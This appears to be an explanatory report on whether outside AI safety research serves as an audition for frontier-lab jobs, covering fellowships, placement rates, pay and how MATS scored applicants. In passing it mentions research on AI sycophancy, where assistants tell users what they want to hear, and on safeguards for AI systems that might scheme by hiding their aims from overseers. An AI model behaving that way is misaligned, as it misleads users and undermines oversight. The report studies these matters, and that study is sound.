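# Outside AI safety research as an audition for jobs at frontier labs

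## What does it mean to call outside safety research an audition?

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Much of it happens at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The rest is outside research, done by staff at non-profits, academics and their students, fellows on short research placements, and independent researchers living on grants. To call outside research an audition is to claim that many of these people hope for a job at a frontier lab, and that this hope changes what they study, how they study it or what they say in public.

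Frontier "labs" are businesses with profit motives, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out. From around 2022, as they began to commercialise their products, they restricted what their staff could publish. Outside researchers don't need a lab's permission to publish, which is much of the reason their independence matters. Some also examine the labs' products directly. METR, a non-profit, runs evaluations of frontier models, which test what a model can do. Redwood Research and Apollo Research, also non-profits, do technical safety research faster than most universities. But outside groups are not fully separate from the labs, since METR's founder and several of its researchers came from them.

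### How people enter the outside field

A newcomer usually moves through a series of programmes. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, a 2026 guide, puts short courses first, such as the five- and six-day courses run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact. ARENA is next, a month of hands-on programming with the kind of model that underlies today's chatbots. Part-time, unpaid online projects follow, such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp, in which a small team works under a senior researcher. The last step is a fellowship, a paid and mentored full-time research placement of a few months, for which the guide estimates acceptance rates of 3 to 10 per cent. Each step helps with the next, and the organisers advertise this. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course page, for instance, promises to make participants strong candidates for fellowships.

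Researchers can also enter the field through grants, without joining a programme. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists Manifund, a platform on which grants can come through within days, and a fund that gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. It warns that the fund is in a transitional period and may pay late, which suggests that an independent researcher's income can be insecure.

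MATS is an independent non-profit that pairs fellows with mentors for about three months of research in Berkeley or London, and often funds them for another six to twelve months. MATS says it has had 631 participants since late 2021, on tracks that include experimental work, theory and governance. The mentors listed in its 2026 call for applications come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from non-profits.

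Anthropic, a frontier lab, runs its own fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fellows spend four months on projects that Anthropic's researchers pitch to them and that fit the company's research priorities. They aim for a public result such as a paper. Anthropic says it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Under the programme's original terms, fellows are not officially Anthropic employees.

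OpenAI (2026) has since announced a similar scheme, whose fellows must produce a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025), a resource list from a careers-advice organisation, puts Anthropic's fellowship under the same heading as the independent programmes MATS and SPAR. Lab-run fellowships are hard to classify, however. Anthropic's fellows belong to the outside field because they are not staff, but their topics follow the lab's priorities by design. A fellow's project is therefore poor evidence of how the hope of a job affects people, and the choices the same person made in the year before applying would be better evidence.

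### The claim in four links

To call outside safety research an audition is to claim four things: many outside researchers want jobs at frontier labs, labs judge them by their visible work, the researchers change that work as a result, and together these changes make outside research narrower, less critical of the labs or less independent of them. The claim fails if any of the four is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

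| Link | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders want lab jobs | Surveys that ask researchers where they hope to work at the time they choose a project | Counts of people who later joined a lab |
| Labs judge visible work | Comparisons of the applicants a lab hired with those it rejected | Advice to applicants about what impresses employers |
| Outsiders change their work | The choices of similar people with and without a lab job in prospect | The popularity of a topic that labs also favour |
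| The field changes as a result | Measures of topics or criticism over several years, traced back to job-seekers' choices | A narrowing of topics with no known cause |

On the first link, wanting to work in AI safety is easy to mistake for wanting to work at a frontier lab. The *Roadmap* assumes that its readers want full-time jobs as technical safety researchers, but MATS alumni have found such jobs outside the frontier labs, at METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute and universities, or have founded their own organisations. Hiring counts can also understate the labs' influence on outside research. The *Roadmap* reports that one cohort of the Anthropic fellowship had 32 places and more than 2,000 applications. If rejected applicants had shaped a year's work around the hope of getting in, that would have affected the field without appearing in any hiring figure.

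The second link turns on legible work, which is work whose quality an employer can judge quickly. Among the research by its fellows, MATS features a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear. The researchers tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found the behaviour in all five. A hiring manager can read that paper in an hour, check the method and form a view of the people who wrote it. Now suppose that another student spends the same months trying to define what it would mean for an AI system to keep its goals while it rewrites its own code. She may finish with three discarded definitions and a much better grasp of why the question is hard. To judge her, the manager would have to know the subject well and retrace the dead ends, and two experts might still disagree. Her project could be the more valuable of the two; it is certainly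 the more expensive to assess. (An "illegible problem", the researcher Wei Dai's term, is something else: a safety problem that company leaders and policymakers find hard to see or understand, though a student could write a perfectly legible paper about one.)

People who advise applicants use the same vocabulary. *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, an older post from the hiring side at Apollo Research, tells readers to "provide legible evidence", do work in the area where they want a job and put it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Apollo is not a frontier lab, and such advice shows what applicants are told, not how frontier labs decide whom to hire.

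John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, at labs as well as non-profits and government bodies. In *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, he reports that the strongest hiring signal is having worked directly with the candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement the employer trusts, and that both outweigh publications. This is a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, but if he is right, "visible" has to include what a mentor sees from day to day. The audience for the audition would then be a few well-placed people as much as the reading public, and its effects might appear in how a fellow treats a mentor's ideas but never in a list of publications.

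The third link is the causal claim, and it is the hardest to test because we would need to know what a researcher would have done with no lab job in view. A partial parallel comes from inside the labs. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications. He said this affected which projects people were willing to take on, since nobody wants to spend a lot of time on a paper that may never be published. This is one man's account, and it concerns staff who already had the job. But it shows how people can decide against a project without being told to, and outsiders would have to do something similar for the third link to hold.

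The fourth link can fail because individual changes can offset one another. If one student leaves theory for a more marketable topic and another, with no interest in the labs, takes her place, the field's range stays the same. The three outcomes in the claim can also occur separately. Outside researchers might cover a wide range of topics and still avoid criticising any lab, or they might crowd into one topic and criticise the labs constantly.

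### Audition, selection or agreement?

A student might work on interpretability, the attempt to understand AI models by examining their internal workings, and get a job at a frontier lab two years later. Her career would fit at least three accounts.

In the first account, she would have preferred to work on something else, perhaps the theory of how an AI system forms goals, but she chose interpretability because labs had interpretability teams and she wanted to join one. This is the audition effect, a change in a researcher's topics, methods or public statements caused by the hope of a lab job. In the second account, selection, she would have studied interpretability regardless of the job market. The lab picked her because it needed that skill, and it passed over an equally able friend who worked on theory. Neither student changed their work in the hope of a job. In the third account, agreement,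 she and the lab each looked at the available problems and judged this one important.

The student's CV doesn't show which account is true, and she may not know herself, since the motives mix easily. The accounts differ on what she would have done without the prospect of the job. She would have worked on something else under the audition effect, but done the same work under selection or agreement. Similarly, a researcher who never publicly criticises a lab may be withholding criticism or may have none.

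Selection can do harm even when it leaves individuals alone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which an industry picks from a varied pool of scientists, funds those whose views and methods suit it, and does not otherwise interfere. Funding leads to publications and publications to promotion, so the favoured approach spreads even though every scientist remains sincere. The argument concerns research money, with cases from tobacco, soft drinks and social media, and it needs adjusting before it applies to hiring. A grant keeps a favoured scientist in the university, where she trains students, while a job at a lab removes her from the outside field. Selection by hiring could therefore leave the outside field with fewer of the people whose work labs like. Fellowships work more like grants, because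 they raise a researcher's standing while she is still outside.

The popularity of interpretability also has possible explanations that don't depend on students wanting to work at a lab. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one branch of the field misguided. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he attributes the surge to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and of associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, academics who study language models, gave a more mundane account in 2024: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and there is free pizza.

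A change in the labs' research interests would be better evidence than another year of a topic being popular. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its interpretability work. If the audition effect is strong, outsiders who want lab jobs should leave interpretability sooner than those who do not. If selection explains the pattern, the same people should keep studying it and fewer of them should get offers. Agreement is harder to test for, since outsiders might leave just because they find DeepMind's reasons convincing.

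### Funders and model access

Outside researchers also depend on funders and on the companies that control the models they study. Either kind of dependence can bias research in the same direction as an audition would, even if no one wants a job.

Most non-profits in the field rely on donations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to work on the arrival of very powerful AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. A researcher who would never accept a job at Anthropic may still choose a topic because a grantmaker likes it. One could distinguish this from an audition effect by comparing researchers who share a funder but differ in whether they want to join a lab.

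Frontier models are closed, so outsiders see only what the companies let them see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues treat this kind of control as a channel of influence separate from money, because a company that limits access to data can prevent independent researchers from gathering evidence. An evaluator who needs to test a model before its release has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if nobody on the team would ever apply there. The desire for access can also make researchers want a job at a lab. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models. They may be overestimating the difference, since some lab employees report having little more access than academics do. Working closely with a lab does not always bring internal access either. OpenAI's fellows work with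 the company's mentors and receive credits for using its models, but they cannot enter its internal systems.

These pressures may become harder to separate as money from the labs reaches the funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, a non-profit's announcement of its 2025 funding, lists the AI Safety Fund among the principal supporters. That fund is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers. Much larger sums may follow. The Next Web cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away 10 per cent a year, that would be about $37 billion annually for all causes, not only AI safety.

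Donors in the effective altruism movement pay for much of the safety research done outside the labs. *EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose*, a 2026 essay on the movement, argues that Anthropic's employees share enough information, friends and financial interest to pull that funding in a common direction. The essay concedes that these employees disagree about many things, that government funding is growing and that the prediction still needs testing. If the prediction holds, a researcher with no interest in working for Anthropic could still have to consider how its employees, as donors, would receive her next paper.

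## How many outside researchers go on to frontier labs?

Nobody has published the share of outside researchers who move to frontier labs. The available figures cover people who completed a fellowship, so they leave out most academics, non-profit staff and independent researchers. Most of these figures come from the programmes themselves, often in advertisements. Somewhat more than a third of past fellows in Anthropic's fellowship have gone on to work for the company. Independent fellowships such as MATS have no reliable comparable figure, though most of their alumni who stay in AI safety seem to work at non-profits.

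### Anthropic's fellows

In December 2025 Anthropic announced on Twitter that 40 per cent of its first cohort had joined the company full-time, according to Blockchain News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program*. When advertising the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic instead told applicants that over 40 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer, though it guaranteed none. By June the figure for offers was 25 to 50 per cent, both in a later Anthropic posting and in Rumage (2026), *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic again reported how many joined, saying that over 35 per cent of fellows from past cohorts came to work there full-time on AI safety.

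Fellows need an offer to join and can turn one down, so the share who joined can't be larger than the share who received offers. If more than 35 per cent of all past fellows joined, then more than 35 per cent had offers, which fits a range of 25 to 50 per cent if those are the rates for the worst and best cohorts. The two figures may also cover different people. Rumage reports that the programme now has five workstreams, including one on machine-learning systems and one on economics and policy, while Anthropic's latest figure counts only those who went on to safety work.

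The early percentages are based on very few people. Anthropic planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 fellows. If it kept to that, 40 per cent means four to six hires, and one more would have raised the figure by seven to ten percentage points. The latest figure, 35 per cent, is based on more people. If it applied to all 200 or more fellows to date, it would mean at least 70 hires, but the true number may be lower because some of those fellows are probably still in the programme or have only just left.

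These fellows are also an unusual group. The advertisement for the 2026 cohorts listed interest in a full-time role at Anthropic among the signs of a good fit. A programme that seeks people who want the job will convert more of them than one that doesn't, so its conversion rate is a poor guide to what outside researchers in general want. Even so, most fellows did not join. Anthropic says it has helped many others into safety work elsewhere, but doesn't say how many.

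The odds are much lower for applicants than for fellows. The *Roadmap* reported that one cohort drew more than 2,000 applications for 32 places. If 35 to 40 per cent of those 32 fellows eventually joined Anthropic, that would be 11 to 13 people, or about one hire for every 150 to 180 applications. This is a rough estimate, because the 35 to 40 per cent rate comes from other cohorts.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

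OpenAI has no placement figures for its safety fellows yet because, according to its announced schedule, the pilot began in September 2026 and runs until February 2027.

OpenAI's older Residency does have figures, but it is not a safety programme, and residents are full employees from the first day. Lazarus (2025), in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*, reported that the company takes about 30 residents a year from fields such as physics and neuroscience, for six months. Nearly every resident who performs well receives a full-time offer, and at that time everyone who had received one had accepted. The offer rate excludes an unknown number of residents who did not perform well. For outside safety researchers, these figures show at most that OpenAI is willing to hire through a trial period.

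Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a comparable rate. Its *Student Researcher Program* places enrolled students with teams at DeepMind and elsewhere in Google for 12 to 24 weeks, in all areas of AI. DeepMind's safety staff also supervise outside fellows through MATS. According to MATS's applicant page, *Google DeepMind*, these fellows build tests and safeguards for AI systems that might scheme, that is, hide their real aims from their overseers. Any fellows later hired would appear only in MATS's figures, if at all.

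### MATS and the other independent fellowships

In its call for the summer 2026 cohort, MATS counted 446 fellows to date and said that about 80 per cent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. A version of the call sent to an academic mailing list specifies that the 80 per cent covers only alumni who graduated before 2025. Excluding later fellows is sensible, because about three-quarters of fellows stay on for the funded extension and many recent ones have not yet looked for a job. But the 446 includes those later fellows, so MATS's figures do not imply that 80 per cent of all 446 work in the field.

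MATS also counts jobs on the labs' safety teams together with safety jobs elsewhere, so the share at frontier labs is unknown. Constellation's Astra Fellowship, a five-month programme at a research centre in Berkeley, does the same. Over 80 per cent of its first cohort work full-time in AI safety, at employers that include Redwood Research and METR as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

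In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) responded. Of the respondents, 49 per cent were working or interning on AI alignment or control (roughly, making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and limiting the damage if they don't). Another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4 per cent) worked on capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful.

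Such a survey is prone to opt-in bias, because people choose whether to answer, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Alumni with jobs in the field have good news to report and probably still read MATS's emails, which may not be true of those who gave up and went back to software engineering. The 72 respondents were 46 per cent of those surveyed, which implies about 157 alumni, of whom some 85 did not answer. Fifty-six respondents were doing alignment work of some kind. The share for all alumni could therefore be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the 85 were doing such work, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone is not enough to show where the true share lies.

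A web page presented as MATS's own analysis reports a newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, though it is unclear who produced or checked the page. The survey had 123 respondents, a little over a quarter of the 446 fellows MATS had counted by the end of that year, and the analysis uses 106 of them. According to the page, the sample is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. The share in a column headed "frontier lab" ranges from 50 per cent in one cohort to 100 per cent in two others. In one of those two, which has 18 people, 94 per cent are also counted as working for an AI safety organisation. The cohorts are tiny and the categories must overlap or be wrong, so the column is useless as evidence of how many alumni work at labs.

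The page is also inconsistent about what alumni gained from MATS. Its text says professional connections and a stronger résumé dominate the answers. In its table, the most common answer is better research or technical skill, with 32 respondents, followed by a stronger résumé with 30, connections with 24 and a reference from a mentor with 21. The text would fit the table better if it grouped the last three answers together. Either way, many alumni valued MATS for how it made them look to employers, but this is the opinion of people who liked the programme enough to fill in its survey.

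The broadest count, which comes from outside the programmes, is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* It collected 647 profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, the largest being MATS with 218 and GovAI, which trains people in AI governance, with 118. About 80 per cent were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. When a commenter asked how many had gone to frontier labs, Clay estimated 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people.

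That 4.5 per cent covers only alumni who work at frontier labs on something other than safety. A total would also include the labs' safety teams, for which Clay gives no number, but his other estimates imply a loose upper limit. If 80 per cent of alumni work in safety and more than half of those are at non-profits, then fewer than 40 per cent of alumni can be on labs' safety teams, and fewer than about 45 per cent can be at frontier labs in any role. The real share must be well below that, since governments, universities and smaller companies also employ some of the alumni who work in safety.

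Clay calls his results directional. He worked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data, and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety. He also found people through LinkedIn, so he missed anyone who never listed a fellowship there, and people who have left the field have less reason to list one. Several of the nine programmes prepare people for policy work, which makes a research job at a lab less likely. The commenter whose question prompted the 4.5 per cent figure had asked for a breakdown by lab and role, including how many alumni now work on capabilities. Clay offered to revisit the question, and he lists the routes from particular fellowships to particular labs among the questions that could still be answered with his dataset. No such analysis appears to have been published.

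### The pay and the odds

Pay partly determines how strongly a lab job might attract an outside researcher. MATS paid its summer 2026 fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, and a listing for Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* gives a stipend of $8,400 a month. Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week. Three recent advertisements give salaries at the labs: Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), for a safety post in the United States; OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026), for a general research cohort of people early in their careers; and OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025). The last column of the table converts each figure to a yearly rate, although nobody holds a fellowship for a year on those terms.

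| Position | Advertised pay | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellow | $15,000 for 12 weeks | $65,000 |
| Astra fellow | $8,400 a month | $101,000 |
| Anthropic fellow | $3,850 a week | $200,000 |
| OpenAI resident | $18,300 a month, plus equity | $220,000 |
| Google DeepMind safety research engineer | $174,000 to $253,000 a year, plus equity | $174,000 to $253,000 |
| OpenAI early-career researcher | $295,000 a year, plus equity | $295,000 |

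A MATS fellow who moves to one of these lab jobs would earn two and a half to four and a half times as much, before equity. MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel, which narrows the gap. Because the stipend lasts only a few months, a fellow's career decision is better judged by comparing the lab salary with one at a non-profit, a university or a government institute, any of which would normally pay more than the stipend.

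Anthropic's fellowship stipend is within the salary range for a safety engineer at Google DeepMind. Much of the financial reward therefore comes with admission to the fellowship, months before any job offer. A researcher who shapes her work to impress Anthropic may want the fellowship as much as the job.

Places at MATS have become much harder to get. The programme accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. Many of the 2025 applicants never finished applying, and counting only those who completed every stage raises that year's rate to about 7 per cent. The page of doubtful origin that carries the alumni survey lists about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers for summer 2026, or 5.5 per cent, so the acceptance rate may have stopped falling. MATS has also moved from two cohorts a year to three.

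A lower acceptance rate means applications have grown faster than places. Some people apply for the research itself, so the new applicants don't necessarily want to work at a frontier lab.

### Who wants a lab job?

Direct evidence on what fellows want is scarce and fairly old. Before a careers fair in the winter of 2023–24, MATS asked its fellows which organisations interested them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top, according to the discussion under the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. MATS was asking whom to invite, so some fellows may have named companies they were curious about but did not want to work for. Mentors also thought that 23 of 56 fellows could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year if they wanted one. That is a forecast of ability, and MATS did not report how many of the 23 tried.

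People discussing the survey disagreed about how to explain its results. A MATS organiser pointed out that most of the cohort were working on topics for which the labs had world-leading teams. A Google DeepMind employee, who admitted to being biased, agreed, noting that 44 per cent of the cohort's research was on interpretability and that outside the labs only Apollo Research and some university groups offered many jobs in it. On this view, the fellows chose their topics first, and their choice of employer followed from that. A commenter who works in AI policy suspected that the influence ran both ways, with some people choosing the topics because they wanted to work at the labs. Neither the commenter nor MATS had data to separate the two explanations.

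The organiser granted that money and status might motivate some fellows, but thought that few would put either above safety. MATS's evidence was its mentors' ratings of how committed each fellow was to reducing the risks from AI. A score of 5 out of 10 described someone who might change focus entirely if safety work became too inconvenient, and 85 per cent of fellows scored 6 or more. Another commenter objected that many of the mentors had themselves chosen to work at labs.

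MATS found that 63 per cent of the fellows who scored 5 or less had a mentor at a frontier lab, against 27 per cent of the others. Less committed people may gravitate to lab mentors, or lab mentors may rate fellows more harshly. MATS's organiser thought both were probably true. The numbers are too small to draw conclusions from, because only eight people in a cohort of about 56 (15 per cent) scored 5 or less, and five of them had lab mentors.

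### Why placement rates can't show changed work

A fellowship's placement rate does not measure how many fellows changed their research in the hope of a job. Suppose a lab hires 40 of a fellowship's 100 fellows. All 100 may have studied what they would have studied anyway, and the lab picked the 40 whose work it liked. Or 70 may have dropped an earlier interest to work on something the lab wanted, and the lab hired 40 of those. The placement rate is 40 per cent in both cases. If the lab froze hiring just before the fellowship ended, the rate would fall to zero, but the 70 would still have changed their topics.

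Better data on where alumni work would not solve this. Clay calls counterfactual impact, or how many people would have entered AI safety without a fellowship, the "Golden Egg" of research on fellowships. Several fellowship directors have told him they want that number, but it would not show whether fellows choose their topics with lab jobs in mind. A fellowship could bring someone into the field who then picks her topics with no thought of a lab. It could also draw someone who would have entered the field anyway towards whatever her mentor's employer is hiring for.

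MATS may already have records that would help a little. If its page on the selection process is accurate, MATS scored applicants for its summer 2026 round and sent roughly the top 600 to the final stage. People just above and just below that cutoff should be similar, so comparing their later research topics and employers would give a fair estimate of how reaching the final stage affects a career. The comparison would miss any changes they made in order to apply, because both groups applied.

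## What do labs and fellowship programmes look for?

Researchers can tailor their work to a future employer only if they have some idea of what that employer wants. Frontier labs' job advertisements list desirable qualities but don't show how the labs weigh one applicant against another. There is more detailed evidence on the MATS fellowship. An anonymous website gives a formula for scoring its summer 2026 applicants and compares the scores with the choices mentors then made. The MATS evidence concerns admission to a fellowship, and hiring for permanent jobs may work differently.

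### Anthropic's criteria

In its advertisement for fellows starting in July 2026, Anthropic requires fluency in Python. It also wants a strong technical background and the ability to "implement ideas quickly and communicate clearly". Experience with machine-learning experiments, language models, open-source programming or one of its mentors' research areas helps but is optional. These areas include interpretability, the oversight of AI systems more capable than their overseers, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it.

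A student who read this a year before applying would have reason to run experiments instead of proving theorems, to work in one of the listed areas and to put her code online. A finished paper should help too, since over 80 per cent of earlier fellows produced one. But the listed areas are broad, and Anthropic says it funds promising people regardless of previous experience. It also checks references, sets technical tests and holds a research discussion, so published work is only part of what it considers. Another criterion is interest in a full-time role at Anthropic, which an applicant can express without changing her research.

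In the same advertisement, Anthropic tells people considering permanent jobs that it expects the most important AI research to be "big science", done by one team on a few large projects, and that it values this over "smaller and more specific puzzles". It recommends its recent papers as the easiest way to understand its direction. An independent researcher can't do big science alone, and the closest she can get is to extend work Anthropic has already begun. This advice could therefore draw outside research towards the lab's agenda, even though Anthropic isn't asking outsiders to change topic.

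### How MATS scored its applicants

MATS described its ideal summer 2026 applicant as someone with strong motivation for a career in AI safety research, previous research experience, and about as much knowledge of the field as a BlueDot Impact course provides. Machine learning experience was "helpful but not required". MATS also advised people to reconsider applying if they mainly wanted a credential or a line on their résumé.

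The scoring formula comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the anonymous website that also carries the confusing alumni survey. The website isn't part of MATS's own site, but whoever wrote it seems to have had MATS's applicant records, including mentors' private ratings of fellows. It spells out the name MATS the same way as MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, and it describes a centralised application review that MATS confirms it now uses. It also cites a memo by a Chris Ackerman. MATS employs a research manager called Chris, but its staff page doesn't give his surname.

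All this makes it likely, but does not confirm, that the analysis came from inside MATS. The notes also mention a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, so an AI tool probably did some of the work. The commentary sometimes contradicts the tables, so the figures below follow the tables.

Before summer 2026, each stream (one or more mentors with a shared research agenda) reviewed its own applicants. The new process had three stages, and *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

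1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed.
2. A language model graded the remaining applications against set criteria. For the empirical track, which about three-quarters of applicants had chosen, MATS combined the grades into a composite score and sent roughly the top 600 to the final stage. Across all tracks, 804 people got that far.
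3. These applicants chose streams to apply to. Mentors could set further tests or hold interviews before ranking the people they wanted. They ranked 189 people, of whom 126 received offers and the rest went on a waiting list.

The composite for empirical applicants was:

composite = 0.50 × (relevance × research skills) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50 per cent), software engineering (30 per cent) and mathematics (20 per cent). The relevance multiplier was 1.0 for experience directly relevant to the streams a person applied to, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. According to *Are the composite weights right?*, MATS chose the weights by judgement.

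Suppose an applicant scores 80 for research skills, 70 for technical execution and 70 for soft skills. (The real scale runs from 0 to 4, but a scale of 0 to 100 is easier to follow.) Her composite depends on how close her past work is to the streams she wants to join:

| Relevance of experience | Research skills after the multiplier | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 80 | 75 |
| Adjacent | 68 | 69 |
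| Distant | 48 | 59 |

If she scored 100 for research skills but her experience was distant, her composite score would be 65, below the 69 she would get with 80 for research skills and adjacent experience. Machine-learning engineering matters less than relevance in this example. It makes up 17.5 per cent of the composite, so a score of zero for it instead of 70 would lower her composite by about 12 points, while distant experience lowers it by 16.

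The multiplier therefore gives applicants a reason to change topic. Someone who wants to join an interpretability stream next summer does better to work on interpretability this year than on a distant topic, even if her research on the distant topic would be better. But the multiplier favours topics that interest MATS mentors, many of whom don't work at labs. The summer 2026 applicants also can't have tailored their work to the formula, because applications closed in January and the website is dated 10 May. At most, they guessed that relevant experience would help, as it does in most jobs.

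### Did mentors agree with the scores?

The composite was a moderately good guide to which applicants the mentors would want. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher composite than a randomly chosen applicant whom they did not. Pure chance would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Across all 1,683 empirical applicants the figure was 0.82, but this is flattering, because MATS had used the composite to decide which applications most mentors would see. Among the 791 people who reached the mentors, it was 0.68. (The website's stage-by-stage count has only 638 empirical applicants at this point, apparently because it defines the group differently.)

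The anonymous author also calculated which weights would have matched the mentors' rankings best. Research skills adjusted for relevance rose from 50 to 57 per cent of the total and mathematics from 7 to 23 per cent, while machine-learning engineering fell to zero. This is weak evidence that mentors don't care about machine-learning engineering, because the calculation included only 65 people whom mentors had ranked, and the engineering and mathematics scores may overlap too much to separate.

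*Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* divides the streams by type of research, and the result also disappears there. Better machine-learning engineers were somewhat more likely to be chosen in all three main groups. Interpretability mentors favoured mathematics and relevant research skills most strongly. Mentors working on AI control favoured software engineering and soft skills, while applicants with better soft skills did worse with mentors who test models for dangerous capabilities. An applicant who prepares for one kind of mentor may therefore gain little with another.

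MATS also asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely their order matched a reference order. Among applicants with scores in the top fifth, mentors ranked 15.1 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent in the bottom fifth, according to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the score's predictive power was 0.65 among all applicants and 0.61 among the empirical applicants who reached the mentors. A high score could reflect knowledge of the field or just agreement with MATS about which risks matter most. Someone with a well-argued but unusual view of the risks would score badly.

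The number of kinds of safety activity that applicants listed, such as courses and research programmes, predicted almost nothing (0.53), so padding a CV with introductory courses doesn't seem to impress mentors much. The overall summary reports that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was a better sign than any other type of reference. This fits what hiring managers told Teichman about recommendations from people they trust.

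These comparisons show whom mentors wanted, and mentors can misjudge applicants. For three earlier cohorts, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme. Test scores, education and reviewers' grades together explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in the three cohorts' ratings. Each percentage is based on only 55 to 67 fellows, and the available information differed between cohorts.

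*Cross-cohort validation & discovery* found that a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. This may be partly because only people who got in were rated, and most of them had done well on the test. But if the test is uninformative, applicants who spent weeks practising for it improved their chances of getting in without becoming better researchers. An applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and whether the fellow published after MATS. This gives applicants a sensible reason to finish papers, though the link with later publications may show only that people who publish tend to keep publishing.

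### How mentors from the labs chose

Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran Megastream, one of the summer 2026 streams. It offers a rare comparison between applicants whom labs accepted and those they rejected, though for fellowship places rather than permanent jobs. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that the stream reviewed about 600 empirical applicants and invited roughly 80 to 112 of them to take a five-hour take-home test in research engineering. Of the 87 who completed it, six received offers. Those six averaged about 32 points, compared with 22 for the 80 people rejected after the test.

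MATS's composite barely correlated with scores on this test (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The 87 applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, so their composites were probably too similar to reveal much of a relationship. Still, choosing research topics to impress selectors helps less with a five-hour test than with a review of past papers. A theorist who is also a good engineer can pass the test, though her topic could have counted against her earlier, when the stream decided whom to invite.

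One applicant's account of the next round shows that relevant experience isn't essential. The applicant joined OpenAI's safety stream for MATS's autumn 2026 cohort with no machine-learning or AI safety experience on their résumé. They had just finished a degree in mathematics and computer science, and had done research in mathematics and automated planning. Eight of the nine streams they applied to rejected them, as did Constellation's Astra Fellowship and OpenAI's own safety fellowship.

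The applicant thought their essay for OpenAI was the main reason they got an interview. It described a research idea in detail, including which models they would use and how early results would change the plan. The interview lasted 25 minutes and mainly tested research taste, the ability to tell which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. They had to present a paper they had received the day before.

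The applicant advises others to propose original ideas and avoid popular topics, and regrets writing an Anthropic essay on a technique that everyone was discussing. If mentors reward originality, competition for places could push some people away from fashionable topics. But this is one success story, and people with similar backgrounds who were rejected everywhere have less reason to write about it. The applicant also had three papers and an internship at a large technology company, so an employer could judge their ability quickly even though the papers were not closely related to AI safety.

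### The dispute over machine-learning skill

Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) set off an argument about whom MATS selects. Kidd, MATS's co-founder and chief executive, wrote in the discussion that the programme's standard had risen with every round for four years. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, replied that the typical participant had been getting weaker for several cohorts. He claimed that by the end of the programme half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

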